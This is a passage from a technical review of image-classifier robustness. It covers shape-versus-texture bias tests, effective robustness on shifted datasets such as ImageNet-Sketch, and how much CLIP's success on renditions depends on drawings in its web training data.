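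Burgert and colleagues also argue that a conflict test measures preference between cues, whereas the question is usually how much a network relies on each one. A network may follow the more conspicuous of two cues when they disagree and still classify images well without it. To measure reliance, the researchers weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories and recorded how much accuracy remained.

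Cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted shape. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the object's overall form, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, reduced texture, and converting the picture to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people took the same test, each seeing only one version of any photograph and answering with written category names instead of icons.

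The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs:

| | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

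DeiT and this version of CLIP are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older CNNs rely mostly on local shape, the form of an object's parts, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance. When they removed two cues at once in a further test, networks pretrained on ImageNet did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

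If these networks do rely most on local shape, the standard account of why they fail on sketches is doubtful, because sketches still contain local shapes. The networks may fail because those shapes differ from the ones in photographs. The edge of a dog's ear in a photograph is a boundary between two shaded regions, while in a drawing it may be a single dark stroke with white on both sides. A network could depend on the first and fail to recognise the second, but Burgert and colleagues did not test sketches.

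Their comparison between cues is also less even than it appears in the table. In their measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture in a photograph, while 6 by 6 shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. A network could lose more accuracy under shuffling simply because shuffling removes more. Stronger smoothing would not solve this problem, because it also blurs the edges. Gaussian blur, for example, left 35% of the texture but only 66% of the shape.

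Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. To test their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges of an 8 by 8 grid on intact photographs. The basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with these lines alone and 0.07 with the pieces actually shuffled. The lines alone therefore lowered the score considerably, and shuffling lowered it further. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that texture dominates, but weaker reason to think that local shape does.

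### A different measure of shape and texture

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) partly agree with Burgert and colleagues but argue that the suppression tests do not fully account for low-level texture and still depend on ratios. A ratio does not show how well a model uses either cue. A model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape share as one that gets 80% and 20%.

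People often disagreed about what the cue-conflict images showed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their answers scored 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. When ImageNet-trained networks could choose from all 1,000 classes rather than a short list, they named the shape correctly in 4% of these images and the texture in 21%. With the short list, the figures were 20% and 30%, so about half of the networks' answers still matched neither cue.

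Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, that presents shape and texture separately. It has 6,000 images from 20 categories, half of them chosen for a distinctive shape (such as hourglasses) and half for a distinctive texture (such as brain coral). For each cue, the score is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct label in the model's ranking of all classes. For example, an image whose correct label is ranked second scores 1/2.

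On this measure, texture made up 0.49 of an ordinary ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This supports the claim that the network has no strong texture bias, though the balance must depend partly on the designers' choice of categories and images. Adversarial training did not increase the use of either cue, which casts doubt on the 2021 study's finding that adversarially trained networks have a shape bias. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those that made better use of shape and texture tended to be more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

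### Shape in models trained with language

Models trained on pictures with captions generally behave more like people. In the suppression test, CLIP kept 75.8% of its accuracy under 6 by 6 shuffling, compared with 76.3% for people. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and found a statistically significant preference for shape in all three. The older cue-conflict test showed such a preference in only one. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), image encoders trained with guidance from language also shifted towards shape on a small cue-conflict set, while standard encoders mostly followed texture.

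Captions may help, since a caption names the object and seldom describes its surface, but the network design and the rest of the training clearly matter as well. DINOv2, which is trained on images without captions, also relied more on shape in Kim and colleagues' test. DeiT, trained on ImageNet alone, kept 73.0% of its accuracy under shuffling, only about three points less than CLIP. A CLIP model built on a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer did very poorly on altered images when Geirhos and colleagues tested it in 2021.

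### What a failed sketch test establishes

If people can name a sketch but a classifier cannot, the classifier has not learned to use the information in the drawing properly. The failure does not show which cue the classifier uses on photographs. The classifier may depend on something the sketch lacks, the pencil lines may resemble another class (AlexNet classified a furry Afghan hound as a mop), or the artist may have changed the object's shape.

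Experiments that change the training provide better evidence. Training AlexNet with the random filters described earlier, which scramble local texture, raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from about 10% to 18%. Reliance on texture is therefore a plausible part of the problem, but the network still misclassified more than four in five sketches.

To identify which missing cue makes classifiers fail on sketches, researchers would need photographs and drawings of the same objects, which ImageNet-Sketch does not have. They could remove background, colour and texture from each photograph, separately and in every combination, at several strengths, and check that people still recognise the results. Line tracings of the photographs, from sparse to dense, would then show the effect of replacing surfaces with lines. Freehand drawings of the same photographs, matched to the tracings for line density,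 would show the additional effect of drawing conventions.

Researchers could also test the texture explanation by adding texture to the sketches. If the explanation is right, filling drawn cats with cat fur should restore much of the lost accuracy, and filling them with elephant skin should make the network label them as elephants. If the fur makes little difference, missing texture was not the main reason the network failed.

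## How should scores on shifted images be compared, and do they predict anything else?

A classifier that names more sketches correctly than another may be better at classifying images in general. If it also names more photographs correctly, its higher sketch score is no evidence of a special ability to handle drawings. To compare models fairly, researchers check whether each one does better on shifted images than they would expect from its accuracy on ordinary images.

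A model whose accuracy drops more can still be the more accurate one on shifted images, so comparing drops alone doesn't show which model is better. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) imagine one model that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted test, even though it drops by 14 percentage points and the first drops by only 5. A classifier that guesses at random would have no drop, despite its low accuracy on both tests.

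*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests models on image changes of continuously varying strength. Larger models lost less accuracy under these shifts. Within DeiT3, a family of vision transformers, this was because the larger models were more accurate on images in general. After a correction for ordinary accuracy, the correlation between size and shifted accuracy was −0.358, so size brought no further gain.

### A near-straight line

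Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Some conditions were synthetic shifts, in which software alters existing pictures, for example by adding noise, blur or simulated fog. Others were natural shifts, which use unmodified images from a new source. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a new test set whose makers repeated ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could, and ObjectNet, which has photographs of objects in unusual views.

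They plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted images against its ordinary accuracy. The 78 models with standard ImageNet training fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for almost all the variation between models on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00 after rounding) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Every standard model scored lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although people do about equally well on both.

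The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so a relation between two percentages has to bend near the top. The logit removes this limit:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the accuracy as a fraction and x / (1 − x) is the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, 75% has a logit of about 1.1, and the logit grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

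In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern more widely, with over 3,000 trained models, many of them trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Miller and colleagues used the probit scale, which is based on the normal distribution and has a very similar shape to the logit. The table gives some of their results. The satellite and wildlife images come from WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets with shifts that arise in real applications.

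| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a recreation of the CIFAR-10 test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The CIFAR-10 test with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife camera photos, after pretraining on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
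| Wildlife camera photos only | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training picture, fell on the same line as modern networks. Training for longer, changing the network's size or using anywhere from 1% to 80% of the training images moved a model along the line but not off it. Taori and colleagues found that training on less of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, lowered accuracy on the original test set and on ImageNetV2 together. A higher score on shifted images can therefore come from almost anything that makes a classifier better at its original task.

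### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the shifted images minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it. Taori and colleagues write it as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracies on the ordinary and shifted tests. The function β gives the line's prediction. Researchers fit it to models that have had no special training for robustness, by choosing the w and b that best satisfy logit(acc₂) = w × logit(acc₁) + b.

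Suppose that ordinary classifiers follow the line logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 2, where ID is accuracy on photographs and OOD is accuracy on sketches. Subtracting 2 on the logit scale divides the odds of a correct answer by e², or about 7.4. Model A gets 75% of photographs right, which is odds of 3 to 1. The line predicts odds of about 0.41 to 1 on sketches, or 28.9%. With invented scores for model A and a model B, the comparison looks like this:

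| | Photographs | Sketches | Prediction from the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 40% | 28.9% | +11.1 points |
| Model B | 85% | 43% | 43.4% | −0.4 points |

Model B names more sketches correctly than Model A, but no more than we would expect from its accuracy on photographs. Model A names many more than we would expect from its own accuracy on photographs, so it is worth studying how it differs from ordinary classifiers.

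A smaller drop can be misleading, because the same line predicts that better classifiers lose less even when they have no effective robustness. The predicted drop is 46 points for a model that scores 75% on photographs and 23 points for one that scores 95%.

Model B is still the better choice for labelling sketches. If engineers had turned model B into model A through some special training, they would have gained 11 points of effective robustness but lost three points of accuracy on sketches. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the accuracy on shifted images after a change in training minus the accuracy before it. They want a useful method to raise both effective and relative robustness.

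The two measures can disagree badly. One of the natural-shift tests scores a model on its worst answer among nearly identical video frames. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but among ResNet-50s, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the shifted test by 8.5 points on average.

### Why the accuracies might line up

In the plots, models with equal ordinary accuracy have similar shifted accuracies, which earlier theory does little to explain. Its usual results limit the difference between the two accuracies to some distance between the two distributions, which would still allow these models to have very different shifted accuracies.

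Miller and colleagues propose a simple case in which a line appears. Two classes each form a round cloud of points in d-dimensional space, with centres at μ and −μ and the same spread σ. A linear classifier has a direction θ and labels each point by which side of the origin it lies on along that direction. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ.

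The shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, then moves the two centres by a distance β in opposite directions along a random line Δ. Putting the new values into the formula for accuracy gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. The last term depends on how closely the direction of the shift matches the direction the classifier uses. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this term is close to zero. All the classifiers then fall near one line with slope α/γ, regardless of how they were trained.

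Real images are far more complicated, but the simple case suggests when to expect exceptions. If a model's training data contain information about Δ, the model's direction is related to the shift, and the model can score above the line. This could happen with a model trained on drawings before a sketch test. The pattern can also break if someone chooses the shift after studying the models.

ImageNet-A is a test chosen that way, because its makers kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in the plot instead of a single line. Models weaker than the ResNet-50 scored near chance. Among stronger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. A very low score on such a test may reflect how its makers selected the images more than how hard the shift is.

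### CLIP and the choice of baseline

In 2021 OpenAI reported that CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted images. On the invented line above, a model that scores 75% on photographs is predicted to score 29% on sketches, a gap of 46 points. Closing three quarters of that gap would raise the sketch score to about 63%. Few earlier methods had moved models far above the line on natural shifts. The best case that Taori and colleagues describe for ImageNetV2 is the Noisy Student model, which reduced the drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

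Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) object to the comparison in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. The ImageNet test is in-distribution for a classifier trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the web. CLIP's ImageNet score may therefore understate how well it learned its own training data. If so, the line predicts too low a score for CLIP on shifted images, which makes its effective robustness too high.

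To show the problem, Shi and colleagues trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC-15M, a public set of captioned pictures, and tested them all on ImageNetV2. When they plotted the ImageNetV2 scores against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models generally lay above the ImageNet models and looked more robust. When they plotted the same scores against accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures, the ImageNet models were mostly higher.

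Their remedy is to use a test set from each training source. Instead of fitting a line, they fit a plane:

logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on test 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on test 2) + b

They applied this to ImageNet and LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. LAION has no class labels, so they made its test set by matching captions with the names of ImageNet classes. The fit used 107 models, some trained on mixtures of the two sources, and did not include OpenCLIP's released models.

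| | ImageNet test only | ImageNet and LAION tests |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the fit on ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| Effective robustness on sketches, 14 LAION models | +8.7 points | −1.1 points |
| Effective robustness on sketches, OpenCLIP trained on LAION | +38.9 points | −1.3 points |
| Effective robustness on ImageNet-R, OpenCLIP trained on LAION | +39.8 points | +7.5 points |

Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP-style models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. The sketch results support this, although CLIP-style models keep some advantage on ImageNet-R. LAION models that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet and then averaged with their original versions also keep an advantage of about 10 points on sketches. The researchers draw no firm conclusion from that case because it is unclear what training distribution an averaged model has.

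OpenCLIP still names far more sketches correctly than an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet score, but under the plane, any advantage that comes with learning LAION well counts as expected. If LAION contains many drawings, accuracy on its test set partly measures skill with drawings, and the correction removes that skill from the result. The single line is suited to asking whether web training helps with sketches, while the plane is better for asking whether a model generalises beyond what its own data would explain.

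The remedy also requires knowing what data each model was trained on. Shi and colleagues could apply it to models with public training data but not to OpenAI's original CLIP, and most commercial models now can't be tested this way for the same reason.

### Shifts that break the line

Effective robustness means little when ordinary models don't follow a line, because there is no sound prediction to subtract. Miller and colleagues found that adding independent random noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images reduced the line's R² to 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93. This agrees with their simple case, in which the line depends on the shift scaling the clouds evenly in all directions.

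Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue samples from breast cancer patients, is a more worrying exception. Classifiers must decide whether each patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the shifted test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals would therefore give a new hospital almost no help in choosing between these models.

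The relation can also reverse, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift. Colored MNIST can produce this when the link between a digit's colour and its label reverses. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods kept high accuracy where colour predicted the label as in training and did poorly where the link was reversed. Adding a training domain with a weaker link in the usual direction didn't solve the problem, but adding one with a reversed link brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy.

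Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark on which the two accuracies line up may be the wrong test of whether a model relies on shortcuts. An invented version of the coloured digits shows why. Suppose that a digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every domain, while its colour gives the right label 90% of the time in training. One classifier uses only colour and another uses only shape:

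| | Training domain | Test with colour right 80% of the time | Test with colour right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Uses shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

When the shift only weakens the colour cue, models that depend more on colour still score higher on both the original and the shifted test, so accuracy on the two tests rises together. A researcher who chose the model with the best shifted score would choose the one that relies on the colour shortcut. Relying on colour lowers the score only on the test where the cue is reversed.

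A rising line suggests that the test may be useless for finding shortcuts, but doesn't prove it. The models' accuracies could also rise together if they all relied on colour equally and differed only in how well they recognised shapes. Adding models trained to ignore colour would help distinguish these cases.

The warning applies to ImageNet-Sketch, because Taori and colleagues say that results on it broadly follow the trends of their other natural shifts. The main exceptions are models trained on extra data. A new classifier that scores higher on both photographs and sketches may therefore rely on texture as much as older ones did. A researcher would have to measure its use of texture directly to show otherwise.

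### Luck in training

Training a network involves random choices, such as its starting parameters and the order of the images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet with identical settings to measure how much this randomness affects their scores.

Some of the variation comes from the test set. Two equally good networks get slightly different pictures right, and one may happen to do better on the particular pictures in the test. Jordan estimated how much variation would remain on an unlimited supply of similar pictures:

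s² = n/(n − 1) × [V − (1/n²) × Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)]

V is the variance of the test scores over the 1,000 runs, n is the number of test images, and eᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. The sum gives the variance we would expect if errors on different images were independent. Subtracting it from V leaves the variance due to real differences between the networks.

| Test set | Estimated standard deviation between runs |
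|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

Networks that are almost equally good at photographs differ noticeably on sketches. Jordan calculates that a typical group of 50 runs would include two that differ by more than one point on sketches. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.36 points, so a half-point gain is weak evidence that one method is better if each was run only once. The patch penalty's one-point gain for AlexNet on ImageNet-Sketch is larger than this much random variation would usually produce. But that AlexNet started from an already trained network, so its results may vary by a different amount.

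Luck matters more when someone trains many networks and reports the best. The best of 20 identical runs would on average beat the mean by nearly half a point on sketches. That run would also do better on new sketches of the same kind, but the advantage barely carries over to other shifts. Differences between runs on ImageNet-Sketch accounted for only 14% of the differences on ImageNet-R, even though the two share some drawings. For ObjectNet the figure was 0.1%, which is indistinguishable from no relation.

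### From one shift to another

Jordan's networks differed only by chance, so they can't be used to test whether a deliberate improvement carries over. Taori and colleagues tested this by comparing models' effective robustness on synthetic shifts and on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Several models scored far above the line's prediction on altered images but no higher than its prediction on ImageNetV2's new photographs.

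Some individual corruptions, such as brightness changes and blur, tracked natural shifts more closely than the average across corruptions did. However, models trained with these corruptions gained little effective robustness on the new photographs, so a test that helps to rank existing models may not be a good training target.

Adversarial training and augmentation have given more encouraging results on renditions than on ImageNetV2, where neither brought a consistent gain. DeepAugment, a method that distorts training photographs, reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R when combined with another augmentation method. One adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points, and its actual accuracy on renditions was 5.7 points higher than before the adversarial training.

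*The Many Faces of Robustness*, which introduced DeepAugment, offers an explanation. It found that some methods help with changes in texture and fine image detail but not with other changes, such as photographs coming from a different country, and that no method it tested helped with every shift. Distorting photographs and turning them into paintings or drawings both disrupt fine detail. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs, so a network gains little there from tolerating strange textures. If this explanation is right, improvements should carry over between shifts that disturb the same features, but we need evidence before assuming that they carry over any further.

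WILDS covers shifts that users actually meet, such as a new hospital, a new camera location or later satellite images. Miller and colleagues found straight lines on some of its datasets, but they trained separate models for each task. Their satellite result, for example, relates accuracy on older satellite images to accuracy on newer ones, so the lines are not evidence that sketch scores predict these shifts. To test that, researchers would need to take pretrained networks that had been scored on sketches, adapt them to each WILDS task in the same way, and check whether those with high effective robustness on sketches also did better than expected after the real shift.

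In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods for estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled shifted data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. One method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold using labelled ordinary images and takes the share of shifted images above it as the predicted accuracy. Yu and colleagues counted a method as effective on a dataset if its ranking of the models had a correlation above 0.7 with their true ranking.

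| Shifted dataset | Effective methods out of 10 |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 9 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 9 |
| PACS | 5 |
| ImageNet with corruptions | 4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4 |
| DomainNet | 2 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 2 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods work on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. The table only partly supports this, because the methods did as well on sketches as on corrupted ImageNet pictures, and almost all of them worked on the natural backgrounds of NICO++. But a method's success on one dataset was a poor predictor of its success on the others. Average thresholded confidence ranked models almost perfectly on ImageNet-Sketch, with a correlation of 0.96, but its correlation on the new hospital's tissue samples was only 0.30.

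*LAION-C* (2025) introduces six new kinds of designed corruption for models trained on web data and presents the dataset as a proxy for unseen challenges. Scores on older corruptions are only weakly related to scores on ImageNetV2, which is a reason to check LAION-C against natural shifts before relying on it as a proxy.

Synthetic changes may be more useful for predicting which pictures models will misclassify than for ranking the models. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, studied what happens when a camera photographs a picture on a screen or in print. Testing every picture this way takes a lot of work, so they looked for an easier way to choose which to test first. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the pictures it normally got right, applied software corruptions, and ranked the pictures by the average probability the classifier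 still gave to the correct class.

Under mild conditions, testing the 20% of pictures ranked riskiest by their corruption scores found 67% of the failures on screen photographs and 45% of those on print photographs. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the original pictures found 58% and 36%, and random selection would find about 20%. When Wei and colleagues reassigned the corruption scores to other pictures of the same class, the ranking became less useful, so part of its value came from the classifier's response to each picture. Software corruptions imitate fairly closely the changes caused by photographing a screen or a print, such as those in brightness and sharpness, but a sketch differs from a photograph in many more ways.

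## Is a sketch test still out of distribution for models trained on web data?

Sketch tests are usually not out of distribution for models trained on web data. ImageNet-Sketch is out of distribution for a classifier trained on ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP and similar models train on hundreds of millions of web pictures, including many drawings.

Web data can contaminate a sketch test in two ways. Sample contamination means the training data contain a test image or a near-copy of it. Domain contamination means they contain other images in the test set's style, even if none is a test image. If engineers deleted every copy of ImageNet-Sketch's goldfish sketches from the training data, they would remove the sample contamination for that class, but many other goldfish drawings would remain.

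### CLIP's robustness comes from its data

CLIP has higher effective robustness than ImageNet classifiers. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible reasons: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of captions in training, the wording of the class descriptions at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains a model to match each picture with its own caption rather than another's.

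To test the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs. They trained one kind of model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both kinds had roughly the same effective robustness, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. The comparison is weak for sketches. None of the caption formats they tried gave a model more than 3% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, so a benefit from captions would have been hard to detect.

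Their other experiment gives better evidence. They trained a network on about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, using only the pictures, then fine-tuned it with class labels found by searching the captions for class names. This labelled only 11% of the pictures. The network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, while a CLIP model trained on the same pictures with full captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were more robust than ImageNet classifiers.

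Rewording the class descriptions raised effective robustness only when it also lowered accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Contrastive training on ImageNet's photographs added little or no effective robustness. Earlier work had ruled out the number of training images as the explanation, which left the kind of images.

Fang and colleagues credit CLIP's "more diverse" training images, but their experiments don't separate two ways that diversity could help. Varied photographs might teach a model features that also work on drawings, or the training data might include drawings.

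### Removing the near-copies

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked whether CLIP does well on sketches because it trained on copies of them. They searched the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M and found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04% of them. The copies alone can't explain much, because a model that got all of those sketches wrong would lose at most 3.1 percentage points of accuracy.

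Training images that merely resemble a test sketch could matter more. The researchers used a trained CLIP model to turn each picture into a vector (a list of numbers), then measured resemblance by comparing the vectors' directions, with a similarity of 1 meaning the same direction. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy in the training data. Part of this difference may come from the drawings themselves, because a conventional drawing of a goldfish, for example, is both easier to recognise and more likely to have similar images on the web.

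Changing the training data avoids this problem. For each test image t, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set:

s(t) = the largest similarity between t and any ImageNet training image

They then deleted every LAION image whose similarity to a test sketch t exceeded s(t), so that no test sketch had a closer match in the remaining web data than in ImageNet. They started with the 200 million LAION images left after removing duplicates, added ImageNet's training photographs, and trained CLIP from scratch with and without the deleted images.

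| Training data | Size | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | 201.0 million | 68.66% | 50.21% |
| The same without close relatives of the test sketches | 192.6 million | 68.34% | 44.78% |

An ImageNet classifier that got 68% of photographs right would be expected to get about 14% of the sketches. The CLIP model still scored 30 percentage points higher, so training images that closely resembled the test images were not the main reason for its success.

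However, many other sketches stayed in the training data. The researchers acknowledged this and said that removing them all would have required a nearly perfect way to recognise sketches. It was also unclear what should count as a sketch, and they mentioned tattoos and small drawings on objects in photographs as difficult cases. They also left open whether CLIP could learn from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognise sketches of dogs.

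### Removing the style itself

The same group took on this harder task a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They sorted web images into "natural" and "rendition" and trained CLIP only on the natural ones.

One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand. Images that kept fine texture, including high-quality computer renderings, counted as natural. Images with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. A third label, "ambiguous", covered images with elements of both or neither, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand. Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original 93% of the time.

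The team used 13,000 of the labelled images to train classifiers that recognise each style, and kept 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for a final test. They chose one classifier for natural images and another for renditions. For each, they raised the confidence threshold until 98% of the validation images it accepted were correct. At these strict thresholds, the natural-image classifier found only 41% of the natural validation images, and the rendition classifier found 35% of the renditions. Applied to the 200 million LAION images, the two classifiers produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million, leaving about 127 million in neither set.

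The natural-image classifier's precision on the final test images was 95%, not 98%, so LAION-Natural probably still contains some renditions or borderline images. These would make a model trained on it look slightly better at renditions than it should.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-B/32, a fairly small version, from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. They also used their classifiers to clean the test sets. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests:

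| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |

The 17.81% covers more than sketches because the rendition column averages seven test sets: ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and five DomainNet domains that range from paintings to Quick, Draw! doodles.

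Accuracy on natural images barely differs between the four models, so the natural-only model's weakness is specific to renditions. The pattern was the same when the team trained on smaller sets, down to 4 million images. On most rendition tests, the natural-only models reached about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on equally large random samples. Their effective robustness on renditions was also much closer to that of ImageNet classifiers, although on natural shifts such as ImageNetV2 they were as robust as other LAION models.

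These results also explain why deleting training images that closely resembled test images had so little effect in the 2023 study. The researchers ran their classifiers on the training set from which that study had removed the most images, and found at least 11 million renditions still in it.

### How much transfer remains

According to the paper's abstract, web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". That is too strong for a model that scores 17.81% on tests where random guessing would average about 0.3%. The model evidently learned something from photographs that works on renditions. In a further experiment, the team added renditions to training sets with different numbers of natural images. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on rendition tests. Elsewhere the paper concludes more carefully that CLIP does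 generalise slightly, but much less than people had assumed.

The natural-only set also lacks ambiguous images. The strict thresholds classed 64% of LAION as ambiguous, though many of these must be ordinary photographs that the classifier was unsure about. The natural-only model's lower score compared with the model trained on a random sample could therefore be due to the missing renditions or the missing ambiguous images.

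The mixtures partly answer this objection. They contain no ambiguous images apart from classification mistakes, yet models trained on them do slightly better on renditions than models trained on the random sample, so clear renditions are enough to restore the lost accuracy. Ambiguous images may still help. By the paper's estimates, the random sample contains 4.5 to 8 million renditions but almost matches the mixture with 13 million. Its ambiguous images could make up the difference, or extra renditions could bring diminishing returns. The researchers expect images with both photographic and drawn elements to help significantly, but they did not test this.

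They also did not control which objects appear in each set. If the tested classes are more common in LAION's renditions than in its photographs, the mixtures gave CLIP more examples of those classes as well as of the style. There is no clear sign of this, since accuracy on natural images fell slightly when renditions replaced photographs, but a sample matched by class would be a better test.

Nobody knows whether the result holds for much larger training sets. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million images, seven times as many as LAION-Natural contains. The paper predicts the same result at that size because the ratio of about 0.4 hardly changed between 4 and 57 million images. This is reasonable, but the paper does not test it. A constant ratio would also mean that natural-only models keep improving on renditions as they train on more photographs, even if they stay far behind.

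The paper's main text gives the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1, but the figure caption gives it as between 1:1 and 3:1. Engineers who want to use this ratio should check the plotted results.

### Photographs in the rendition tests

The test sets had contamination of their own. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 1,000 images from each test set by hand and found that most of the rendition sets included natural images:

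| Test set | Natural images per 1,000 | Ambiguous images per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49 | 14 |
| ImageNet-R | 22 | 119 |
| DomainNet sketch | 24 | 34 |
| DomainNet clipart | 48 | 19 |
| DomainNet painting | 101 | 104 |
| DomainNet infographic | 134 | 146 |
| DomainNet Quick Draw | 0 | 0 |

A model that can't recognise drawings can score a few points on these tests by recognising the photographs in them. This matters most for weak models such as AlexNet, which got 12% of ImageNet-Sketch right. If AlexNet recognised half of the photographs in the set, they would account for about 2.5 of those 12 points.

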